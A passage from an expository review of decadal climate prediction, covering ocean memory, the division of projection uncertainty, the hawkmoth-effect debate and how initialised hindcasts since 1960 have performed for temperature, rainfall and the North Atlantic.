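After five years, about 8% of the anomaly is left. If the world is now 0.1 °C above its trend line, the forecast for the fifth year should be 0.008 °C above it, which is too small to notice. Over the same five years, a warming trend of 0.2 °C per decade adds 0.1 °C, about thirteen times as much. Single years typically scatter around the trend by about 0.1 °C too. *The Potential to Narrow Uncertainty in Regional Climate Predictions* (Hawkins and Sutton, 2009) puts the standard deviation of the global mean around its smooth trend at roughly 0.10 °C in observations and 0.12 °C in models.

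The starting state looks more useful for predicting the average of all five years than for predicting the fifth year alone. The five fractions above average 28%, because the early years keep much more of the anomaly than the fifth. In this toy climate, the starting state explains about 15% of the variance of the five-year average but only 0.6% of the variance of the fifth year. A good score for "years 1–5" may therefore come mostly from the first year or two.

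Averaging also reduces the scatter. If years are independent and have a scatter of 0.10 °C, the standard deviation of a five-year average is $0.10/\sqrt{5} = 0.045$ °C. The chance that a given year is warmer than the year five years before it is about 76%, but the chance that a five-year average is warmer than the previous five-year average is about 94%. With a correlation of 0.6 between neighbouring years, the 94% falls to 87%, because warm years tend to follow warm years and the fluctuations cancel less.

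Averaging over a large area works for the same reason, provided that the signal has the same sign throughout. Greenhouse warming more or less meets this condition, so averaging can offset a cold month in Siberia against a warm one in Europe and keep the warming that both places share. Averaging works less well for rainfall. When a storm track moves north, one country gets wetter and its neighbour drier, so an average over the two loses most of the signal as well as the noise.

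### Why the ocean has the longest memory

The column of air above a square metre of sea has about the same heat capacity as the top 2.5 metres of water. Suppose a patch of sea is 1 °C too warm and loses an extra 10 watts per square metre to the air. At that rate, a patch 100 metres deep would take about 16 months to lose the extra heat, and one 500 metres deep would take six and a half years. The loss shrinks as the patch cools, so the last of the heat takes longer to escape. Soil loses its extra heat much sooner because the warmth of a single summer only reaches down a few metres.

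A long memory does not guarantee that a climate model will beat a simple forecast. Hasselmann (1976), in *Stochastic climate models*, explained slow climate variations as the response of sluggish parts of the system to random weather. A windy winter cools the water, the next winter's weather adds to or offsets that cooling, and the water temperature can drift for decades even though the weather has no memory. If this were the only process, the future weather would be unpredictable and the best possible forecast would be the present anomaly fading at a fixed rate. That forecast is the blend of persistence and climatology, and it needs no climate model. To do better, a model has to predict something more, such as where the currents will carry the heat.

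For ocean forecasts to help predict the climate on land, the ocean also has to affect the land. Lorenz noted that the difference in average weather between two patterns of sea temperature is much smaller than the variation in weather under either one. Estimates of that difference from small samples can easily be wrong, so a forecaster may predict the Atlantic correctly and still learn little about next year's rainfall in Spain.

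El Niño has larger effects around the world than any other internal fluctuation of the climate, but Gavin Schmidt wrote in 2009 that forecasts of it lose skill rapidly after about six months. He concluded that decadal forecasts probably do worst in the regions with the best seasonal forecasts, because El Niño dominates the climate there from one year to the next and cannot be predicted years ahead.

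### Dividing up the uncertainty

Hawkins and Sutton tried to measure how much of the uncertainty has each of three causes. They took 15 climate models, each run under three emission scenarios, and fitted a smooth curve to the temperature in every run from 1950 to 2099. They counted the wiggles around the curve as internal variability, the disagreement between the curves of different models as model uncertainty, and the difference between the scenario averages as scenario uncertainty. They assumed that the three are independent, so the variances add up:

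$$\text{total} = V_{\text{internal}} + V_{\text{model}} + V_{\text{scenario}}$$

Emissions in the three scenarios start to differ in 2000, but global temperatures stay nearly identical until around 2025. Differences between scenarios account for a very small share of the uncertainty in both global and regional projections at lead times under about 30 years.

The shares of the other two causes depend on the averaging period. Figures in Hawkins and Sutton's appendix allow a rough calculation for global temperature at the start of the forecast. The models' estimates of the warming up to 2000 differed with a standard deviation of about 0.055 °C. Internal variability had a standard deviation of 0.12 °C for single years and about 0.05 °C for ten-year averages. When these are squared to give variances, internal variability makes up about 83% of the combined variance for a single year, but only about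 45% for a ten-year average.

For regional temperature averaged over the first decade, Hawkins and Sutton found that internal variability made up 40–60% of the total uncertainty in most places, and more in northern Europe and North Africa. Nearly all the rest was model uncertainty. Rainfall is harder to predict. In *The potential to narrow uncertainty in projections of regional precipitation change*, Hawkins and Sutton (2011) found that internal variability was the largest source of uncertainty everywhere in the first decade, and in many regions until the third.

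Initialised prediction could help here, but only to a limited extent. By their estimate, a 20% reduction in the internal part would cut the total by 8–12% in a typical region. They also illustrated what initialisation might achieve for the global mean by halving the internal variance in the first decade and assuming the benefit declined to zero after 20 years. They based the halving on a single Met Office system and called it illustrative.

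The division has some weaknesses. It measures how much the models disagree, which isn't the same as how wrong they are, because all 15 could share an error. The models' internal variability also ranged widely, from 0.06 °C to 0.20 °C for single years of global temperature. For ten-year averages it was typically 0.05 °C, more than double the 0.02 °C estimated from observations, although fitting a curve to such a short observed record may have removed some of the real fluctuations. Finally, the figures are for projections, not initialised forecasts. Initialised forecasts all start from about the same observed temperature, so disagreement between models should begin near zero and grow. Hawkins and Sutton knew of no research at the time on how fast it grows.

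Later work replaced the fitted curves with large ensembles, each made up of dozens of runs of a single model. The runs share the same equations and forcing, so they differ only through internal variability. Lehner, Deser and colleagues (2020) used these ensembles to repeat the division of uncertainty in *Partitioning climate projection uncertainty with multiple large ensembles and CMIP5/6*. They found that model uncertainty was often larger in CMIP6 than in CMIP5, partly because the CMIP6 models warm more on average. In *Insights from earth system model initial-condition large ensembles and future prospects*, Deser, Lehner and colleagues describe the limits that internal variability sets on projections as irreducible, especially for single regions and decades. The only way around these limits is to start the model from the observed state of the climate, which helps only as long as the climate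 system keeps some memory of that state.

### Perfect-model experiments

Researchers can estimate how long the climate's memory lasts by using a model to forecast its own runs. They simulate several centuries, choose a date in the simulation, and treat what follows as reality. Then they restart the model from that date many times, with tiny changes to the starting state. They can make the test more realistic by giving the new runs only the kind of information that real observations would supply.

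The runs drift apart, and the experimenters compare their spread with the ordinary range of the long simulation. Let $\sigma_e^2(\tau)$ be the variance among the restarted runs at lead time $\tau$, and $\sigma_c^2$ the variance of the long run. A common measure is

$$P(\tau) = 1 - \frac{\sigma_e^2(\tau)}{\sigma_c^2}$$

$P$ is close to 1 at the start and reaches 0 when the restarted runs differ from each other as much as randomly chosen years do. In the toy climate with a correlation of 0.6, $P$ after $\tau$ years is $0.6^{2\tau}$, or 36% after one year and 0.6% after five.

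In climate models, the large-scale ocean is predictable for much longer than the paths of individual storms, which diverge within a couple of weeks. Schmidt summarised the perfect-model results as predictability of "a few years to a decade" for the broad statistics of ocean anomalies. The North Atlantic is usually considered the region most likely to reach the long end of that range, because slow changes in its circulation can carry a signal for years. The tropical Pacific, where El Niño occurs, is much less likely to.

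In these experiments the forecaster has the exact equations of the world to be predicted, which nobody has for the real climate. The results therefore set an upper limit on forecast skill only for the model's own world. An experiment overestimates how predictable the real climate is if the simulated ocean is too sluggish, and underestimates it if the simulated weather is too noisy. Researchers have since found models that predict real fluctuations better than they predict their own runs (the signal-to-noise problem). Variability differs threefold among Hawkins and Sutton's models, so it is also unlikely that all of them have a realistic memory of past conditions. A perfect-model result is a good reason to try a forecast, but only weak evidence that the forecast will work.

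### Can small errors in the equations ruin a forecast?

The perfect-model design leaves out errors in the equations, which some philosophers and statisticians think are the more serious problem. In *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014) argue that an ensemble can deal with an uncertain starting state, but that nothing comparable exists for an error in the equations. They claim that even the slightest such error in a nonlinear model compromises its ability to give probabilities that people can act on. They call this the hawkmoth effect, after a moth that is better camouflaged than a butterfly.

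Their example is a fish pond. Let $r_t$ be the number of fish in week $t$ as a fraction of the most the pond can hold. A forecaster uses the first equation below, while the pond really follows the second:

$$r_{t+1} = 4r_t(1-r_t)$$

$$r_{t+1} = (1-\varepsilon)\,4r_t(1-r_t) + \varepsilon\,\tfrac{16}{5}\left(r_t - 2r_t^3 + r_t^4\right)$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the results of the two equations never differ by more than 0.005 over a single week. Frigg and colleagues ran 1,024 nearby starting values through both equations. The results overlapped fairly well after two and four weeks, but had almost nothing in common after eight. The forecaster gave high probabilities to events that didn't happen and very low ones to events that did. In 2,048 repetitions with other starting points, the forecaster's probabilities at eight weeks agreed with the correct ones only about a quarter of the time.

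They then imagined a casino that sets its odds from the forecaster's four-week probabilities, which still look fine on a graph. The gamblers have no more information than the casino, and each bets on events whose probabilities fall within a fixed band. Most of the simulated casinos lost their £1 million within a few rounds, and none lasted beyond about 40 rounds.

Frigg and colleagues argue that this problem is not limited to fish ponds. They appeal to structural stability, which roughly means that a small enough change to the equations will change the system's behaviour only slightly. Mathematicians have shown that many systems with several dimensions lack this property. Frigg and colleagues therefore conclude that anyone who uses a nonlinear model for prediction should have to show that it is structurally stable. They acknowledge that these are plausibility arguments, not proofs.

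Eric Winsberg and several co-authors have disputed almost every step of the argument. Goodwin and Winsberg (2016), in *Missing the Forest for the Fish*, treat it as an analogy and look for differences between the pond and real predictive models that weaken it. Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2017) give a mathematical reply in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths*. Structural stability is an extremely strict condition, and a system fails it if the equations arbitrarily close to the original include even one that behaves in a qualitatively different way. Failing it doesn't mean that most nearby equations give bad forecasts, or that the errors ever get large. According to Nabergall and colleagues, models of the solar system lack structural stability and still predict extremely well.

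They also object to the pond example. The usual definition covers only equations that can run backwards, and the forecaster's equation can't, because 0.3 and 0.7 both lead to 0.84. They also consider a difference of 0.005 after one week too weak a test of closeness. They prove that any bounded function can be added to an equation and pass this test if it is scaled down enough, so some nearby equation will always behave as badly as one likes. The example doesn't show that the errors climate modellers make are of this sort.

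These objections seem right about the mathematics. But Nabergall and colleagues accept that errors in the equations often do more damage than chaos. Seven to ten days before Hurricane Sandy reached land in 2012, the European weather model predicted its landfall near New York very accurately, while the American one predicted it would head out to sea. They want such cases judged one by one, without presuming the worst. Frigg and Smith (2022), in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, reply that the criticisms fail and restate the claim as a conditional, that if a model's dynamics are structurally unstable, errors in its structure limit its probability forecasts in principle.

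The pond example is less alarming for five-year averages than it looks. The forecaster's equation roughly doubles a small error every week, so an error of 0.005 after one week reaches 0.64 after eight, most of the way across the pond's range. Errors in the atmosphere double about every three days, so seven doublings take three weeks, and the pond forecast fails at about the point where weather forecasts do. After 16 and 32 weeks, the two sets of pond results looked more alike again, and both were close to the equation's long-run behaviour. A five-year average of global temperature is more like this later stage. Frigg and colleagues object that similar equations needn't have similar long-run behaviour, and that a climate under changing forcing has no fixed long-run state to settle into. That is a fair point in general, but there is some evidence against it for global temperature. Hawkins and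 Sutton's 15 models differed in much more than one small term, yet 90% of their estimates of the warming up to 2000 fell within about 0.09 °C of the average of 0.22 °C. Tuning may explain some of that agreement, but it is hard to reconcile with extreme sensitivity to small errors.

The worry is more serious for the North Atlantic. Nabergall and colleagues mention that some models predict a massive collapse of the overturning circulation as the world warms, while others with similar ocean mixing do not. A collapse within five years would be surprising, but if such similar models can differ on that, they may also differ on smaller changes in the current. The forecasts with the longest memory depend on those smaller changes. Frigg and colleagues themselves say that the severity of the problem depends on how detailed the prediction is. In climate science, they mainly criticised a set of official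 British projections detailed enough to include the temperature of the hottest day in central London in 2080.

They also suggest a partial remedy, which is to set a minimum probability for every event. When the casino treated no event as less than 5% likely, most of the winning gamblers stopped winning, and with a minimum of 20% all of them did. But a minimum also makes forecasts less informative. If a region has a dry year one year in four, a forecaster who can never go below 20% can barely indicate that next year will probably be wet.

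## Hindcasts: what initialised models have reproduced since 1960

Hindcasts test whether models can use slow changes in the ocean to predict the climate years ahead. Modelling centres have run tens of thousands of simulated years for this purpose. Correlations with observations exceed 0.9 for global temperature, but the hindcasts show no detectable skill for most rainfall beyond the first year.

### The experiments

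The ENSEMBLES project pooled four forecasting systems, which together made 12 runs from each of ten start dates, spaced five years apart between 1960 and 2005. CMIP5 kept the five-year spacing and used 3 to 10 runs per model, although some centres started forecasts every year. Ten start dates give at most ten forecasts for each lead time, so one that happens to start just before an El Niño can noticeably change a score. CMIP6 moved to yearly start dates.

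The largest set of hindcasts from a single model comes from the US National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR). Yeager, Danabasoglu and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Near-Term Changes in the Earth System*, describe 40 runs started each November from 1954 to 2015. The 2,480 runs each last just over ten years and total about 25,000 simulated years, eight times the minimum for CMIP6.

NCAR also had 40 uninitialised runs of the same model with the same forcings. Comparing them with the initialised runs shows what starting from observations adds, but only if both sets are large. For summer rainfall in northern Europe, Yeager and colleagues estimated how much the correlation for the uninitialised runs depends on chance. Its 90% range is about 0.3 wide with 40 runs and about 0.7 wide with five. A study with five uninitialised runs could therefore find a large gain from initialisation, or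 none, depending on which five it had.

In 2019 researchers pooled hindcasts from seven models, most of them from CMIP5, giving 71 runs for each start year from 1960 to 2005. They compared these with up to 56 uninitialised runs of the same models and scored only the average of years 2 to 9, excluding the first year, when seasonal forecasting methods already have some success.

### Temperature with and without the trend

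Van Oldenborgh, Doblas-Reyes and colleagues (2012), in *Decadal prediction skill in a multi-model ensemble*, asked how much of the skill of the ENSEMBLES hindcasts would survive without the warming trend. They had no uninitialised runs of the same models. Instead, they defined the trend as the part of each temperature series that rises in proportion to the carbon dioxide concentration, and subtracted it from forecasts and observations alike. (A straight line gave much the same answer.) These are the correlations they found:

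| Quantity | Year 1 | Years 2–5 | Years 6–9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Global temperature | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Global temperature, trend removed | 0.84 | −0.39 | 0.39 |
| North Atlantic index | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| Pacific index | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Sahel rainfall | −0.49 | 0.38 | 0.46 |

The North Atlantic index is that ocean's surface temperature minus the global ocean average, so it contains little of the warming trend. (For years 2–5, the paper's text gives 0.74 and its graph gives 0.84. The graph also shows a slope of 0.74, so the figure in the text is probably the slope, given by mistake.) The Pacific index mostly follows El Niño in the first year and a slower, wider pattern after that.

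Every number in the table comes from nine or ten forecasts. By a standard approximation, a correlation of 0.57 from nine independent cases is compatible with a true value between about −0.15 and 0.9. The −0.39 for years 2–5 is probably a random fluctuation around a low correlation, as van Oldenborgh and colleagues say.

The ENSEMBLES hindcasts reproduced global temperature to within 0.05 to 0.08 °C, but beyond the first year nearly all of their correlation with observations came from the warming trend. In the first year they did better than the trend alone because a forecast started in November predicts El Niño well for about half a year, and global temperature responds to El Niño three to six months later.

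Volcanic eruptions explain much of the failure after that. The largest departures from the trend between 1960 and 2009 were the cool spells after Agung (1963), El Chichón (1982) and Pinatubo (1991). The ENSEMBLES hindcasts left out every eruption after the launch date, which a real forecaster could not have known about either. Older uninitialised models that included the eruptions, and usually changes in the sun as well, had a correlation of 0.85 with observed global temperature in years 2–5 with the trend removed. Much of the variation in global temperature around its trend over several years is therefore predictable only if the timing of eruptions is known in advance. CMIP6 hindcasts also include eruptions after the launch date, which gives them an advantage over real forecasts.

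Van Oldenborgh and colleagues found correlations of 0.5 to 0.8 over most of the globe with the long-term trend included. When they removed it, almost as many regions had negative correlations as positive ones. Alaska's apparent success came from three cold spells that happened to coincide with long La Niñas. They singled out only the North Atlantic and the eastern Pacific, partly because long simulations had already led researchers to expect slow variability there.

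Models that reproduce the global trend well can still get the trends in some regions wrong. In the ENSEMBLES hindcasts, central North America and the North Pacific warmed, though in reality they hardly did, and Europe and China warmed more slowly than observed. Outside the Arctic, the initialised runs had about the same errors as the uninitialised ones.

The newest comparison, *New framework for benchmarking decadal predictions leveraging the PCMDI Metric Package* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026), gives similar results with much more data. It scored 11 CMIP6 systems with a combined 109 runs, launched every year from 1960 to 2016. Temperature correlations stay high through the first five years because of the warming trend, but the mean square skill score, which also penalises swings of the wrong size, drops sharply after year 1. The average of years 1–5 scores better than year 1 alone. Skill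 is highest in the tropics and lowest around Antarctica. Even in year 1, the correlation over land tends to fall below 0.6, a common rule of thumb for the minimum useful in practice.

In the NCAR ensemble, starting from the observed state reduced the squared error of five-year forecasts over land in western Europe, around the Mediterranean and in parts of Africa and Asia, compared with the uninitialised runs. Nearly all of that gain came in summer, and the winter gains were confined mainly to north-east Africa and Arabia. Some of the European gain may come from starting closer to the observed warming trend, since the gain shrank when Yeager and colleagues removed the trend.

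### Separating the gain from initialisation

Comparing the correlations of initialised and uninitialised runs is a weak test where the warming trend dominates. Both contain the trend, so both correlations are close to the maximum and can hardly differ. In the pooled ensemble of 2019, for example, initialised hindcasts of summer temperature in the subpolar North Atlantic, south of Greenland and Iceland, correlate with the observations at 0.98, and the uninitialised runs at 0.95. The difference of 0.03 could easily be chance ($p = 0.29$).

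The 2019 method removes what the two sets have in common before it scores anything. Let $o$ be the observed anomalies, $f$ the average of the initialised runs and $u$ the average of the uninitialised runs. Subtract from $o$ and from $f$ the part that a linear regression on $u$ can explain:

$$o' = o - r_{ou}\frac{\sigma_o}{\sigma_u}\,u, \qquad f' = f - r_{fu}\frac{\sigma_f}{\sigma_u}\,u$$

Here $r_{ou}$ and $r_{fu}$ are the correlations of $o$ and $f$ with $u$, and each $\sigma$ is a standard deviation. The remainder $o'$ is the part of the observed climate that the uninitialised runs cannot account for. If the correlation $r'$ between $o'$ and $f'$ is positive, the observed starting state helped to predict $o'$. For the Atlantic summers $r'$ is 0.69 ($p = 0.05$), so the same forecasts now show a clear gain.

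But a high $r'$ can refer to a very small remainder. The method therefore also reports what share of the predicted signal comes from initialisation, where $r$ is the ordinary correlation of $f$ with $o$:

$$\frac{r'\,\sigma_{o'}}{r\,\sigma_o}$$

In the Atlantic example, $\sigma_{o'}/\sigma_o = \sqrt{1-0.95^2} = 0.31$, so initialisation's share of the predictable signal is $0.69 \times 0.31 / 0.98$, or about 22%. The uninitialised runs already contained most of the predictable signal in summer temperature, even in the ocean where initialisation helps most.

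The average of a limited number of runs, $u$, still contains some random noise. Subtracting it from both series leaves the same noise in both remainders, which makes $r'$ too high. The researchers estimated this effect by splitting the uninitialised runs into two halves and using one half for each series. It was about 10%, which they subtracted.

Under this method, a forecast doesn't score better just because the uninitialised model warms too fast, since the regression rescales $u$ to fit. Correcting subtler errors does raise the score. For example, if the model's ocean reacts too weakly to a volcanic eruption, starting from observations adds the missing effects, which last for years in the real ocean. This improves the forecast, but it doesn't show that the model can predict internal variability.

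The 2019 team used this more sensitive test and found gains in temperature skill over western Europe, western Africa and the Middle East that simply comparing correlations had missed. They also found that the overall map of skill looks much the same without initialisation, and that the gains mostly occur where the uninitialised runs already had some skill. Their temperature results are therefore quite compatible with those of van Oldenborgh and colleagues. The two papers differ mainly on rainfall and air pressure.

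### The North Atlantic warming of the 1990s

The best evidence for initialised prediction is the warming of the subpolar North Atlantic around 1995, when its surface temperature rose by roughly 1 °C in about two years. From the late 1960s to the early 1990s, the region had been colder in summer than the uninitialised models simulate.

In the winters around 1988 to 1994, the pressure difference between the Azores and Iceland was unusually large, and strong westerly winds chilled the Labrador Sea. The cold made the surface water denser, so it sank. More dense water at depth strengthens the Atlantic overturning circulation, which carries more warm water north some years later. A forecaster who knows the density of the Labrador Sea in the early 1990s can therefore expect warming without knowing the winds of 1996.

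Yeager and colleagues attribute the long-range skill of an earlier NCAR system in the subpolar Atlantic to how well its starting states reproduced the observed changes in the Labrador Sea. NCAR's newer hindcasts seem to succeed for the same reason. In the newer ensemble, initialisation raises the correlation for heat in the top 295 metres of the subpolar Atlantic by more than 0.4 in forecast years 1–5, 3–7 and 5–9. No other region shows such a large and lasting gain, and removing the trend changes it little.

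The region also warms in the uninitialised runs in the late twentieth century, but their overturning circulation weakens at the same time, so the heat presumably enters through the surface. In the initialised runs, currents carry the heat in. The two sets of runs can therefore produce similar temperatures for different reasons, and the correlation map may overstate the skill of the uninitialised runs.

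*Improved decadal predictions of North Atlantic subpolar gyre SST in CMIP6* (Borchert, Menary and colleagues, 2021) compares how well CMIP5 and CMIP6 models reproduce the region's surface temperature since 1980. At a lead time of 5 to 7 years, the initialised CMIP5 hindcasts explain 42% of the observed variance and the uninitialised runs 8%. In CMIP6 the figures are 88% and 77%, so initialisation adds less skill in the newer models, and forcing probably caused more of the temperature changes than researchers had believed. Runs forced only by volcanoes and the sun explain about 55% of the variance. El Chichón and Pinatubo erupted during this period, so part of the warming in the 1990s may have been a recovery from volcanic cooling.

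A forecaster in 1990 could have measured the Labrador Sea but couldn't have known that Pinatubo would erupt in 1991, so the 88% overstates what was achievable at the time. Starting from observations still helps, because it improves the size of the swings, which are too small in the uninitialised CMIP6 runs.

The record since 1960 is also a small sample, because the North Atlantic has been through only two or three large swings in that time. A correlation of 0.8 over that record is encouraging, and there is a physical mechanism behind it, but it reflects a few events counted repeatedly in many overlapping forecasts.

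### The Pacific

Choi and colleagues found that initialisation improves year-1 temperature forecasts for the tropical Pacific, where El Niño develops, in all of their models, but that the gains fade rapidly at longer lead times. Studies of individual El Niños use shorter forecasts than decadal prediction does. *Precursors, Pathways, and State-Dependent Reliability of Long-range ENSO Prediction* (2026), for example, uses 24-month hindcasts from a newer NCAR model, with 20 runs launched every three months from 1970 to 2019.

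The Pacific also has slower swings, in which the tropical east stays relatively warm or cool for a decade or two. It turned warm around 1976 and cool around 1998. The ENSEMBLES correlations of 0.46 and 0.36 for this pattern beyond the first year are not statistically significant, though the uninitialised models did no better than about 0.1. The pooled ensemble of 2019 did only slightly better with the pattern. Its forecasts for 1998–2014, compared with those for 1978–1994 after removing the global average, reproduced the warmer North Atlantic and the faster warming of the Arctic and land. In the Pacific they reproduced some of the change in the north, but not the relative warming in the west and south.

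Initialisation can make forecasts of the Pacific worse. NCAR gets its starting state for the ocean by driving an ocean model with historical winds and heat fluxes, so errors in the winds cause errors in the ocean. In the wind record used for its earlier system, the trade winds were probably too strong before 1975 and weakened too much afterwards. When the full climate model ran freely from these starting states, it tended to produce false El Niños in forecasts launched between about 1955 and 1974, and false La Niñas in those launched between about 1985 and 2005.

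For the 2018 ensemble, the NCAR team replaced the tropical winds with those from other reconstructions, and most of the problem went away. Yeager and colleagues believe this change accounts for much of the improvement over the earlier system. Some of the problem remains. Forecasts should not improve with lead time, but those for parts of the tropical Pacific still score better in years 5–9 than in years 1–5, probably because the jolt at the start degrades the early years.

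### Rainfall, air pressure and storms

The Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, is the most promising case for rainfall. When the North Atlantic is warm compared with the rest of the tropics, the tropical rain belt moves north and the West African monsoon brings more moisture. Predicting Atlantic temperatures well could therefore improve forecasts of Sahel rainfall. In the NCAR ensemble, the correlation with observed Sahel summer rainfall in forecast years 3–7 is 0.78, against 0.11 for the uninitialised runs. However, repeating the latest five-year average does almost as well, and Yeager and colleagues estimate that an ensemble needs 30 runs or more to beat it with confidence.

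It is unclear why the Sahel is predictable. Van Oldenborgh and colleagues found a correlation of 0.54 in older uninitialised models that included eruptions and −0.11 in those that did not, which suggests that forcing matters a lot. But NCAR's uninitialised runs also include eruptions and have almost no skill. The 2019 ensemble gives intermediate evidence, with a correlation above 0.6 and a significant contribution from initialisation.

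NCAR's predictions of summer rainfall in northern Europe have a correlation of 0.68 with observations in years 3–7, and initialisation accounts for 0.25 of that. The 2019 ensemble also has a band of skill above 0.6 across northern Europe and Eurasia, but initialisation adds little to it. Its scores cover whole years rather than summers, which may explain the difference. In both cases the predicted swings are much smaller than the real ones. This signal-to-noise problem is why such large ensembles are needed.

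Forecasts of air pressure have the same problem. The 2019 team examined the North Atlantic Oscillation, the pressure difference between the Azores and Iceland, which strongly affects European winters. The forecasts rise and fall at about the right times, with a correlation of 0.49 ($p = 0.02$). But from the 1960s to the peak around 1990, the observed index rose by 0.87 hectopascals per decade and the forecast index by only 0.13. The mean square skill score is therefore 0.17, which is not significant.

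The claim of "robust" skill for rainfall and pressure deserves some caution, because the 2019 test may somewhat overstate the significance of the results. Its eight-year averages run from 1962 to 2014, a period that fits at most six without overlap. The test allowed for the overlap by resampling start dates in blocks of five, which seems short when neighbouring averages share seven of their eight years.

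Choi and colleagues' results are also much less favourable. With 109 runs from newer models, they found useful skill for rainfall only in the tropical Pacific in year 1, and nothing significant anywhere at longer lead times. Differences between the two tests could explain this. Choi and colleagues used a rainfall record that begins in 1979 and scored single years and five-year averages, whereas the 2019 team started in the 1960s and scored eight-year averages over land. The Sahel went from wet years in the 1950s and 1960s to severe drought in the 1970s and 1980s, and a record that begins in 1979 misses the whole decline. If this explains the difference, the favourable results are correct for that period but depend on one long swing, and we can't tell from this record whether the models would predict the next one.

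Observed rainfall in the northern mid-latitudes decreased slightly overall from 1979 to 2014, but none of the 11 CMIP6 models reproduced this trend, even in the first year of a forecast.

Warm Atlantic decades tend to have more hurricanes, so skill in predicting the Atlantic's temperature could plausibly carry over to hurricane frequency. In 2010 a Met Office team reported skilful hindcasts of that frequency over several years. But both kinds of skill depend on the same few swings in Atlantic temperature, so a good score for hurricane counts adds less evidence than it might appear to.

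The evidence for ocean life and carbon is weaker still. The NCAR ensemble simulates plankton growth, which matters for fisheries, and its forecasts agree well with NCAR's own reconstruction of the ocean for up to a decade. This is potential skill, because the comparison is partly between the model and itself. Satellite estimates suitable for a real test covered only 2003 to 2015. The first-year forecasts agreed with these estimates in the Canary Current off north-west Africa, a major fishing ground. Yeager and colleagues did not score forecasts of the ocean's uptake of carbon.

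### The Southern Ocean and the eastern Pacific

The most persistent failure is in the seas around Antarctica. From 1979 to 2014 the Antarctic region cooled slightly, by 0.03 °C per decade, and sea ice in the South Pacific sector expanded by about 205,000 square kilometres per decade. Most models in Choi and colleagues' comparison instead produce warming and shrinking ice. Some, such as the Canadian CanESM5, produce growing ice at short lead times but shrinking ice at longer ones. The ordinary drift correction can't fix an error in the trend.

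Standard models also warm the eastern tropical Pacific too much. In recent decades it has warmed less than the western side, but most models simulate the opposite. This error affects simulated weather on other continents, because the temperature contrast between the two sides drives the trade winds and determines where the heaviest tropical rain falls.

Yeager, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Reduced Southern Ocean warming enhances global skill and signal-to-noise*, tested whether the coarse grid was the cause. They built a version of the NCAR system with cells of about a tenth of a degree in the ocean, fine enough to simulate eddies directly, and a quarter of a degree in the atmosphere. They compared its forecasts for years 1–5 with ten runs per start date from the 2018 ensemble, whose cells are about one degree wide.

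The fine-grid forecasts are clearly better than the coarse version in the south-eastern tropical Pacific and the Pacific part of the Southern Ocean, where the correlation rises by more than 0.5 even with the trend removed. Rainfall skill increases significantly over 25% of the globe and decreases over 17%. Some of the largest benefits are on the west coast of the United States, where the coarse version has negligible rainfall skill even with 40 runs.

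In years 1 and 2, the fine-grid system forecasts the Southern Ocean better than the coarse system does, but not the tropical Pacific. Its advantage in the tropical Pacific appears from year 3, when the coarse system's Southern Ocean forecasts deteriorate. This order suggests that the error begins in the south and spreads to the tropics, as several other researchers had proposed, but nobody has yet tested this by correcting the Southern Ocean alone.

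The finer grid only partly repairs the problem. Averaged over all longitudes, the Southern Ocean still warms in the fine-grid hindcasts, and its temperature correlates negatively with the observations. The hindcasts were also launched only 21 times, every other year from 1976 to 2016. The fine-grid system starts from a different, generally more realistic reconstruction of the ocean, so the effect of the grid can't be separated from that of the starting state. The gain from initialisation is unknown because no large set of uninitialised fine-grid runs exists. Most of these gaps arise because each simulated year takes about 100 times as much computing as in the coarse version.

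### Whether skill has grown

The clearest improvement between model generations is in the subpolar North Atlantic, where the variance explained by initialised hindcasts rose from 42% in CMIP5 to 88% in CMIP6. But the uninitialised runs improved even more, so the gain from initialisation fell from 34 percentage points to 11. *Decadal prediction of North Atlantic subpolar gyre SST in CMIP6* (Mignot, Borchert and colleagues, 2020) reports the same pattern in the correlations. The better scores seem to come largely from better forcings or a better response to them. That is good news for projections as well as forecasts, but it doesn't show that the models have become better at using the ocean's memory.

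Upgrades to NCAR's prediction system have had mixed results. Repaired winds improved predictions for the Pacific and the Sahel, but the 2018 ensemble predicts surface temperature in the subpolar Atlantic no better than its predecessor. The fine-grid version is worse there, apparently because its reconstruction of the ocean follows the observed changes less closely.

Predictions of rainfall over land show little sign of progress from CMIP5 to CMIP6. The large ensembles of 2018 and 2019 showed skill that the 12 ENSEMBLES runs could not establish, mostly because averaging more runs removed more noise. The 2026 comparison, which used 109 newer runs, did not show this skill again, although its shorter record makes skill harder to establish.

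In some of the newer systems, the influence of the starting state also fades quickly. *ArchesClimate* (2025) presents a machine-learning system that generates extra decadal runs and is trained on the CMIP6 hindcasts of a French model. Runs of that model launched together are no longer correlated with one another after two to five years, and the starting state plays only a modest role. Extra runs that need little computing could help bring out a weak signal, but they are unlikely to make the starting state's influence last longer than it does in the French model, or to correct that model's errors in the Southern Ocean.

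## Why hindcast scores can mislead in both directions

Hindcasts cover years whose outcome is already known. That knowledge can enter the hindcast through the model, the forcings, the drift correction or the benchmark, and it usually raises the score above what a forecaster could have achieved at the time. But hindcasts can also score worse than a well-made forecast would, because many use too few runs to detect a weak signal, and the early ones start in years when few ships were measuring the ocean.

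### Tuning to the past

Parameterisations contain numbers that theory does not settle, such as how fast cloud droplets turn into rain. Modellers tune these numbers to make the simulated climate resemble the observed one, so they use the same decades to help build the model and to test it. *Standard assessments of climate forecast skill can be misleading* (Risbey, Squire and colleagues, 2021) lists tuning among the reasons why hindcasts can make a model look more skilful than it is, but doesn't measure its effect.

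Choosing a model version by its hindcast score can inflate that score. If a centre tested 20 versions of a model, none with any skill, on ten independent past forecasts, the best would have a correlation of about 0.6 by luck alone. The real effect is probably much smaller, because modelling centres mostly tune to the average climate and the planet's energy balance, not to hindcast scores.

Repairs are a more likely way for hindsight to raise hindcast scores. NCAR's earlier hindcasts produced false El Niños, so the team replaced the tropical winds that caused them and then scored the new system on mostly the same years. The repair had a good physical reason, but a team launching forecasts in 1985 would not have known it was needed.

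One remedy is leave-out testing, in which modellers hide part of the record while building the system and score it only on that part. This works for a statistical method that a computer fits from scratch, but less well for a climate model, because a modeller who hides the 1990s from the computer still remembers that the North Atlantic warmed then. Only forecasts published before the events remove the problem completely.

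### Eruptions that nobody could have forecast

CMIP6 hindcasts include eruptions that happened after the launch date. If a centre launches a hindcast every November from 1960 to 2005, Agung, El Chichón or Pinatubo erupts within five years after 13 of the 46 launches, and within nine years after 21 of them.

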